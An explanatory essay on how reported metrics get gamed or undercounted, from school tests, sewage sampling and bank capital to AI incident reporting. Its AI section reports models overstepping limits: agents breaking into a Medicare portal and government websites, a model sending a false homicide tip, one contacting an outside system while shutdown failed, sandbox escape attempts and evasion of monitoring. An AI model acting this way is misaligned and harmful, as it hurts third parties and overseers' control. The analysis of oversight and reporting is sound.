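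Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to work with two different sets of answers.

Chicago had known about the problem since at least the mid-1980s, when 23 suspect schools did much worse on a retest than comparison schools. But the 2002 retest came nine years after the earliest scores in Jacob and Levitt's data, and by then most of the pupils concerned had left elementary school.

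### Southern Water's missing samples

Southern Water treats sewage for a large part of south-east England. The Environment Agency limits the pollution that treatment works may release. It took the samples itself until around 2010, when it gave that job to the water companies. Staff at the works were not supposed to know the sampling dates in advance.

Ofwat, which regulates water companies' prices and service, found in 2019 that Southern Water had manipulated sampling at its wastewater treatment works. Staff found out when samples were due and, at works that might fail, arranged for tankers to take wastewater away so that nothing was flowing out when the sampler arrived. The company called this an "artificial no flow". The sampler could truthfully record that there was nothing to sample, and the works avoided a failure. Southern Water then overstated its works' performance to Ofwat, which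 helped it avoid financial penalties.

A sewage works that serves a whole town should rarely run dry, so a count of no-flow visits would have been a simple warning sign. Ofwat opened its investigation in June 2017, when the Environment Agency was already conducting a criminal investigation into the company. The misreporting had gone on since 2010. Ofwat relied heavily on internal documents that it could force the company to hand over, because the samples that would have shown the pollution didn't exist.

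Southern Water agreed to a £126 million package, of which about £123 million went to customers through lower bills and £3 million was a fine. Ofwat had set the fine at £37.7 million but reduced it because of the payments to customers. Part of the package replaced penalties the company would have paid if it had reported honestly, so the punishment was less than £126 million.

In the criminal case, Southern Water pleaded guilty to nearly 7,000 illegal sewage discharges at 17 sites between 2010 and 2015, and in July 2021 a court imposed a much larger fine of £90 million. That investigation had grown out of concern about contaminated shellfish beds, where Southern Water could not influence the findings as it could at its own works by controlling when there was something to sample.

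### Pressure on the Doing Business index

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, came to rank about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It drew on questionnaires that mainly local lawyers and accountants filled in. The Bank had no obvious reason to want any particular country to rank well. A low rank carried no penalty, but governments set themselves targets for climbing the list, and some paid the Bank for advice on reforms that would raise their rank.

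In 2017, a draft of the next edition put China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then seeking more capital from its member governments, and China was one of its largest shareholders. WilmerHale, a law firm that the Bank's board hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that Chinese officials had complained, and that senior staff in the president's office and Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressured the team that produced the report. Managers considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's. In the end, the team revised some of China's answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and the published report ranked China 78th.

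WilmerHale also found that staff had altered data for the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was one of the governments that paid for advice. Team members told the investigators they had feared retaliation if they objected.

Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her. The Fund's board reviewed them in October 2021 and decided they didn't conclusively show she had acted improperly. The Bank accepted that the data were wrong.

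Bank employees reported the problem internally in June 2020, almost three years after the altered Chinese ranking came out. The Bank suspended the report that August, published corrected rankings in December, and discontinued the report on September 16, 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings. The evidence came mostly from emails and interviews, which outside readers of the rankings could not have obtained. The published rankings didn't look strange either, because the manipulation had left China at the same rank as the year before. Jacob and Levitt, by contrast, could search for classrooms whose scores had changed suspiciously.

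## Counting failures: injuries, self-driving disengagements and AI incidents

Southern Water's treatment works had few recorded failures because samplers so often found nothing to sample. Any count of failures can go wrong in a similar way, even where nobody cheats, because a failure enters the count only if someone notices it and reports it:

$$\text{reported failures} = \text{true failures} \times \text{share detected and reported}$$

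Suppose one organisation has 100 failures in a year and reports 20% of them, for a count of 20. A second has 60 failures and reports 50%, for a count of 30. The second is safer and knows more about its own faults, but it would rank below the first in a league table of reported failures.

The share in the formula is the share of failures an organisation notices multiplied by the share of those it reports. An organisation that notices half its failures and reports 40% of those also ends up at 20%. Fines for concealment can raise the share reported. They do not raise the share noticed and may lower it, because an organisation that stops looking for failures has none to conceal and can file a low count every year without submitting false data.

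Serious failures are harder to miss or hide than minor ones, so a regulator can get a more complete count by counting only deaths and explosions. But there may be so few of these that the count mostly reflects luck. Counting minor failures gives larger numbers but leaves more room for judgement about what to include.

### Injury rates

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires many employers to keep a log of injuries and illnesses at work. A case is *recordable* if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. A cut that needs stitches is recordable, while one that a nurse closes with adhesive strips usually isn't. The rate is

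$$\text{recordable injury rate} = \frac{\text{recordable cases} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The 200,000 hours are a year's work for 100 full-time employees, so a firm with 6 cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3.0 cases per 100 full-time employees. The average for private employers in 2023 was 2.4.

Most firms are too small for their injury rate to be a reliable measure of safety. Suppose contractors with 100 full-time workers each have an underlying rate of 2 injuries per 100 workers a year. If injuries happen independently, about 14% of these firms will have none in a given year and another 14% will have four or more. A client that hires only those with no recordable injuries would be selecting for luck. For a firm with 10,000 workers and the same underlying rate, the reported rate would usually fall between 1.7 and 2.3. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 takes about 77,000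 workers, yet much smaller firms publish theirs to two decimal places.

Matthew Hallowell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 17 years of injury data in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021). (TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is another name for the same figure.) They attributed 96–98% of the variation in the rate to chance and found no discernible association between the rate and deaths.

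Underreporting makes comparisons between firms less reliable. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical data on the same workers. At contractors whose staff thought the firm took safety seriously, 47% of recordable injuries were missing from the log, compared with 81% at those with a poor attitude to safety. At these rates, a careless contractor with 100 injuries and a careful one with 36 would both report 19. The figures would not show the careless firm or its potential clients that it had the worse record.

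### Texas City

A company can also count its injuries accurately and still miss the main danger. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, the vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign of acceptable *process safety*, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Most recordable injuries are things like falls, cuts and strains. Handrails and gloves prevent those but don't stop a tower from overfilling. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, but a release raises the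 injury rate only if it hurts someone.

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, responded in 2010 with a standard for process safety indicators in four tiers. The top two cover leaks above set sizes, and companies are supposed to report these leaks publicly. The third covers near-misses, such as a pressure-relief device opening, and the fourth covers routine matters such as overdue inspections. The lower two tiers are for a plant's own use. That division seems sensible, because plants find and classify small events too differently to be compared fairly. A plant can still learn a lot from its own near-misses, provided its managers don't discourage people from recording them.

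### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were free to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean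 recent record.

NASA has received more than two million reports. It warns readers not to use them to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people have more reason to report than others. The system is very good at revealing failures, partly because nobody is penalized when the total rises, but for the same reason the total can't be used to measure performance.

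The FAA later offered air traffic controllers similar protection. Reported errors, mostly cases of controllers letting aircraft get too close together, then rose by 53%, from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting. The Transportation Department's inspector general wasn't convinced, because errors had also risen by 39% at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where computers had long detected them automatically. Without this automatic detection, nobody could have checked the FAA's explanation. If actual errors rose by 39% everywhere, the share reported rose by only about 10% (1.53 ÷ 1.39 = 1.10), so most of the increase may have been real.

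### Miles per disengagement

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California with a human safety driver had to report their *disengagements* to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year. A disengagement was a switch to manual control because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the driver to take over. Newspapers divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

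Google decided for itself whether safety had required the driver to take over. It simulated what the car would have done otherwise and left out cases it judged harmless, so its drivers took over far more often than its reports suggest. Its first report listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. Drivers initiated 69 of them, and in the simulations the car would have hit something in 13 of those 69 cases. That count of 13 is the most informative figure in the report, but it depends entirely on Google's simulator.

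| Company and period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, year to November 2018, all disengagements | 79,745 | 69,510 | 1.1 |
| Apple, from July 2018, "important" ones only | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
| Baidu, 2019 | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo, 2019 | about 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |

Apple's miles per disengagement rose almost two-thousandfold when it changed what it counted. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported about 206 miles per disengagement in 2018. In 2019 it ranked first, ahead of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, though few people in the industry thought Baidu had the best cars. Baidu had only six disengagements that year, so chance alone could have put its figure anywhere from roughly 8,000 to 49,000 miles.

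Companies also chose where to drive. A motorway at night produces fewer disengagements than central San Francisco, where testing does more to improve the cars. A company could also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. The American nuclear industry similarly worried that counting manual reactor shutdowns would encourage operators to delay them, but a resident inspector can at least see a reactor operator's decision.

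The reports also left out a lot of driving. Tesla generally reported no autonomous miles on California's public roads because it classed its system as driver assistance. Companies no longer had to file once their cars moved from testing to commercial service, so the metric covered a shrinking share of the self-driving cars the public encountered.

In April 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of hard braking, cars that get stuck, and system failures that affect driving. The proposal was part of a rewrite of its rules that continued into 2026. Hard braking has a physical definition, so it leaves less to the company's judgment than "safe operation" did. Since July 2026 California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so someone outside the company can detect the failure.

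### Crashes

Crashes are harder to exclude through narrow definitions. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore cannot exclude a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before it.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. A crash involving driver assistance no longer counts just because the car was towed, and minor crashes of fully automated cars count only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Some of these changes cut needless paperwork, but totals from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable.

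Detection still varies between companies. Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other carmakers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warns that this difference affects the counts, and it partly explains Tesla's large share of reported driver-assistance crashes. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why some of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the deadline.

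Companies sometimes report a crash but leave out the most serious details. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, in addition to a $1.5 million civil penalty. The omission was unlikely to stay hidden for long, since the car had recorded the incident and the victim survived.

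### What counts as an AI incident

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*, among other duties. The California act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
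- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

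The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went through the legislature has the same four categories. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definitions as closely tracking California's and New York's. The three states' laws differ more in their deadlines.

| State | Takes effect | The clock starts when the developer | Time to report | Maximum fine |
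|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | discovers the incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and Illinois also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of any imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's fines were originally going to be ten times higher, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

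When the reporting clock starts probably matters more than how long it runs. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's legislators insisted on a reasonable-belief standard because California's wording requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. A developer in California could spend a month investigating and then claim that it discovered the incident on the last day. Reasonable belief makes that harder, but none of the three clocks starts when the incident happens, and a developer that doesn't monitor its models will rarely have grounds to believe that one has occurred.

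Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the fourth sets a high bar for deception. This avoids most arguments over trivial cases, but may produce very few reports. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A single year with no reported incidents would be weak evidence that few occurred. If developers reported an average of three a year, about 5% of years would have no reports by chance, and if they detected and reported only half of all incidents, the true average would be six.

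### How long it took to notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, in Australian time:

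| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented it by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives 84 days between the intrusion and the notification, probably because it was still 18 June in America when the agent got in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion and at least another 29 to tell anyone outside the company. The prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after the email, so the government caused some of the delay.

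California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. But the access probably wasn't a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the target was somebody else's portal.

A regulator could ask for both delays, but couldn't calculate them from the reports that the state laws require. California's form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the date the developer discovered the incident. Adding it would help a regulator tell whether a company was slow to notice an incident or knew about it and didn't report it promptly.

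The delays vary enough to be informative. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes when a model in training contacted an outside system without permission on 20 September 2026, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. Tom's Hardware reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Reporting only the time to detection would make this response look successful because it would leave out the failed shutdown.

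Average delays can also mislead, because a company can only calculate them for the incidents it finds. Suppose a developer detects ten incidents one day after each occurs, then searches its old records and finds ten more that are 90 days old. Its average delay rises from 1 day to 45.5 days, even though it has found twice as many incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare access through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without that review, its average would look better. A regulator would need to ask for the delays from live monitoring and retrospective reviews separately to avoid discouraging the reviews.

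It could also estimate how many incidents the monitoring misses. Suppose the monitoring flags 40 incidents in a set of records, and an independent team searching the same records finds 30, including 12 that the monitoring flagged. The monitoring caught 40% of the team's incidents. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 100. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but both will tend to find the obvious cases, so the true total is likely to be higher.

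### Tens of thousands of incidents

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining a very large number of cases in which models had misbehaved, including by bypassing safeguards and trying to avoid monitoring. Most of these cases are not known to have caused harm, and the total includes failed attempts.

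An incident count is hard to interpret without the number of tests run. As Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* points out, companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate can produce tens of thousands of incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 1.5% of runs of one test, which the company had designed so that the model couldn't complete the task any other way. A developer that runs 500,000 tests and finds a problem in 2% of them has 10,000 incidents. One that runs 50,000 and finds a problem in 10% has only 5,000, although its failure rate is five times as high.

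Reporting failures per run would help, but the developer chooses the runs, just as the car companies chose the roads. Adding half a million runs on tasks that give a model no opportunity to misbehave would halve many failure rates. To prevent that, a regulator would have to specify which kinds of run count in the denominator.

Developers also decide which events count in the numerator. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, but it didn't consider any of these actions breaches, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). That may be a fair description, but it is also the sort of judgement Google's engineers made about disengagements.

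Disclosure by one company can raise the totals at others. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Some of these incidents had happened months earlier. Someone counting by date of disclosure would conclude that developers suddenly had much less control over their models in the summer of 2026, even though much of the increase came from developers starting to look for incidents.

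### Federal reporting since October 2026

As of mid-September 2026, no US federal law generally required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, described two other kinds of rules that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. Neither would usually cover an alarming test result that harmed nobody.

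The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website, the force announced that notification was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no mention of penalties or enforcement in the statement. On 17 October, the force's head, Jay Clayton, was still discussing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk (2026). A reporting duty with no penalty for omission or falsehood is hard to distinguish from a request, although a company that wants government contracts may comply anyway.

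The force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. In the same week, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much wider definition than the states use. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance's central term is a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but generally not if an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving. The guidance also covers near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

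The Medicare access and the visa applications would probably both qualify as control incidents. The definition would give a regulator far more cases to learn from than the state laws, but two companies could disagree in good faith about what is "significant", so counts under it would be a poor basis for ranking developers. The petroleum industry keeps near-miss counts for each plant's own use for the same reason.

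The wider definition also makes candid reports riskier for companies. Hoefer points out that a report detailing what engineers knew and when could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but its Attorney General, who enforces the act, can share them with other agencies. The federal force has warned that it won't tolerate delayed notification. None of this resembles the bargain that NASA and the FAA offer pilots, although AI companies have far more to lose than a pilot does, and protecting them from penalties for serious negligence would be hard to defend. A narrower version could protect prompt reports of near-misses while still allowing penalties for actual harm.

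A separate federal rule, still under White House review on 11 November, would require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule wouldn't close the gap, because it applies to the company that experiences the incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and the hospital noticed, the hospital would have to report it.

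Several bills in Congress would have required AI developers to report incidents, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to consider reporting deadlines but has not yet created a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from its creation, until 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations.

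## What has reduced gaming: audits, independent measurement and paired metrics

In most of the cases so far, the people who produced a figure worked for the organisation it described. Governments have sometimes changed this by choosing the auditors themselves, installing automatic monitors or asking for payroll records. Researchers have measured the effect on the figures. Bank regulators instead added a second, cruder limit that doesn't depend on banks' own estimates of risk.

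### Auditors the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An outside auditor visits three times a year and measures the factory's air and water pollution. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor. The regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate or close a factory that filed no audit. Even so, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, when doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

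Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
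- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges repeated readings at some of the other plants too. Auditors under the old system had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% of the repeat readings did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The repeat readings showed that this bunching came from auditors making the numbers up, not from factories cutting pollution exactly as far as the law required.

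Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten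 times the limit. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The study tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Two results suggest that the accuracy bonus and the repeat readings each helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus began. At plants still under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a recent repeat reading, even though it had no effect on their pay.

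The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers' very tentative estimate of the benefit is $7,300. But about 30% of plants filed no audit in each year, and auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day. Two years is also too short to tell whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and regulators no choice over the assignments.

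Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. A regulator with only two or three qualified auditors could still pay them itself and repeat some of their tests.

### China's blue-sky days

From 2000, large Chinese cities had to publish a daily air pollution index. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", and the yearly total was part of local officials' evaluations. The cities reported their own data. In 2007, Chengdu reported 52 days just under the cut-off and none just over it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

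Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for the same pattern in confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. Their test compares how common readings are just above the cut-off ($f^+$) and just below it ($f^-$):

$$\theta = \ln f^+ - \ln f^-$$

If a city reports honestly, the numbers of days just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly equal and $\theta$ close to zero. A city with 12 days just above the cut-off for every 30 just below would have a $\theta$ of about −0.9. Closing factories for a few days can produce more readings below the cut-off, but weather and thousands of separate polluters make it almost impossible to hit an exact value, so closures shouldn't cause a sudden drop in the number of days just above the cut-off.

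About half the cities had such a cliff in their readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), whereas chance alone would flag about 5%. The researchers found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue. Suspicious readings were more likely on clear days with little wind, when pollution wasn't dispersing but no haze contradicted the official figure. Cities may not have needed to invent numbers. Ghanem and Zhang point out that a PM10 average required only 12 hours of valid data, so a city could discard the dirtiest hours and blame faulty equipment. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year.

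In 2012, the central government announced a network of automatic monitors that send readings to it and to the public in real time. This makes it much harder to report only the cleaner hours, according to *E vs G*, a paper on Chinese companies' accounts. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch to automatic monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Cities switched on different dates, so a change in the weather can't explain the rise. New instruments that read higher might explain some of it, but the estimates varied a lot between cities. Just over 70% of cities had a positive estimate, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Underreporting had been worse in poorer and more polluted cities, according to Greenstone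 and colleagues. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false figures had probably left them less protected.

A 35% rise is far too large to come only from understated readings on days near the cut-off. If a city understated pollution by 10% on one day in ten, its yearly average would fall by only about 1%. Many stations must have understated pollution on ordinary days too. Testing for a sudden drop in the number of readings just past the cut-off can't detect this, because subtracting a similar amount from every reading leaves the distribution smooth. The two studies cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that statistical tests of reported data can miss most of the manipulation.

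Automatic monitors also can't stop a city from cleaning up briefly for an important date. BIV's *How China's quick blue sky fixes make pollution worse* describes a study of 189 cities between 2013 and 2016, in which the air quality index was 4.8% lower than usual for the season during annual political meetings. The equipment also needs maintenance, and the government later auctioned contracts to run the stations to six firms that were supposed to prevent local interference. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* checks the stations' data against satellite measurements, which are much less precise but harder to influence from the ground.

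### Payroll records in nursing homes

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars, based partly on how many staff they have. Homes used to report their own staffing figures for the two weeks before an inspection. A law required a switch to payroll data by March 2012, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Analysis shows widespread discrepancies in staffing levels reported by nursing homes*. The government started collecting the data in 2016 and began using it in the ratings in April 2018, according to VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

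Payroll-based staffing figures were lower than the earlier figures at 70% of the 15,399 nursing homes in a study described in McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. The average fall was 12%, according to a separate Kaiser Health News analysis that McKnight's also covered. Not all of the difference was falsification, because a home that expected an inspection could bring in extra staff for a fortnight. Payroll data deals with both problems because it covers every day of the year, and a home that invents hours for a nurse would have to explain why it has no record of paying for them.

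That only works if somebody compares the submissions with the payroll. The health department's inspector general did so for March 2024 (HHS OIG, *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information*, 2026). The records didn't support the hours in 45 of 100 sampled entries on registered nurses. The auditors estimated that about 938,000 hours nationally, or 5% of the total, lacked proper support. LeadingAge (2026), which represents non-profit homes, lists the reasons, which include meal breaks, training and shifts nobody worked. Some homes also left out hours they had paid for, which looks more like carelessness than gaming. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) adds that CMS, the agency in charge, had failed to make sure homes corrected problems found in earlier audits.

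An error of 5% is still better than 12%, though the 5% figure covers only registered nurses. The bigger weakness may be that the government's star ratings averaged staffing over each quarter, so a home could have plenty of nurses on weekdays and too few on Sundays. HHS OIG found that 7% of homes reported at least 30 days below a required staffing level in 2018. Averaging makes it pointless for a bank to shrink its balance sheet for one day, but it can hide the days when a nursing home has too few nurses.

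### Two limits on bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the owners' money in it, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. International rules set two minimum ratios. In the first, each asset $A_i$ has a risk weight $w_i$, so that a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. The second treats all assets alike:

$$\text{risk-weighted ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\sum_i w_i A_i} \qquad\qquad \text{leverage ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\sum_i A_i}$$

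For the highest-quality forms of capital, the basic minimums are 6% and 3%, before various extra buffers.

The risk weights are easy to manipulate because large banks can use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A lower estimate means a lower weight, so the bank has to hold less capital. Colliard (2015) notes that the rules rely heavily on these self-reported measures and that models can be very wrong. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs had several losses in a row of a size that its models implied should occur once in $10^{135}$ years.

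Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found signs of gaming in German loan data. Banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain, which suggests gaming rather than error. According to an earlier version of the paper, the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a bank that expected 10 defaults per 1,000 loans would have had 15 to 20. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher interest rates, according to another early version. The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky and charged customers accordingly, but reported less risk to the regulator. As a result, large banks needed less capital and lent more, at the expense of smaller banks that didn't use models.

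After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added the leverage ratio as a second limit. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets:

| | Bank A (mortgages) | Bank B (business loans) |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk weight | 20% | 80% |
| Risk-weighted assets | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Capital | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio (minimum 6%) | 10% | 5% |
| Leverage ratio (minimum 3%) | 2% | 4% |

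Bank A easily meets the risk-weighted minimum but would go bust if its mortgages lost just over 2% of their value. It fails the leverage requirement. To meet it, Bank A has to raise another $1 billion or sell a third of its assets, because adjusting a model wouldn't change the ratio. Bank B, by contrast, has plenty of capital for its size but too little for its risks.

The pair doesn't prevent all gaming. If Bank B changes its model so that the average weight falls from 80% to 60%, its risk-weighted ratio rises to 6.7% and it passes both tests with the same loans. The leverage ratio limits how much a bank can gain this way. Once the average weight reaches 50%, the two minimums require the same capital, and lowering the weight further doesn't reduce the capital the bank needs. To deal with cases like Bank B, regulators agreed in 2017 that risk-weighted assets from a bank's models couldn't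 be less than 72.5% of the figure under standard weights. If the standard weight for Bank B's loans were 100%, its risk-weighted ratio could be no higher than about 5.5%, and it would fail that test.

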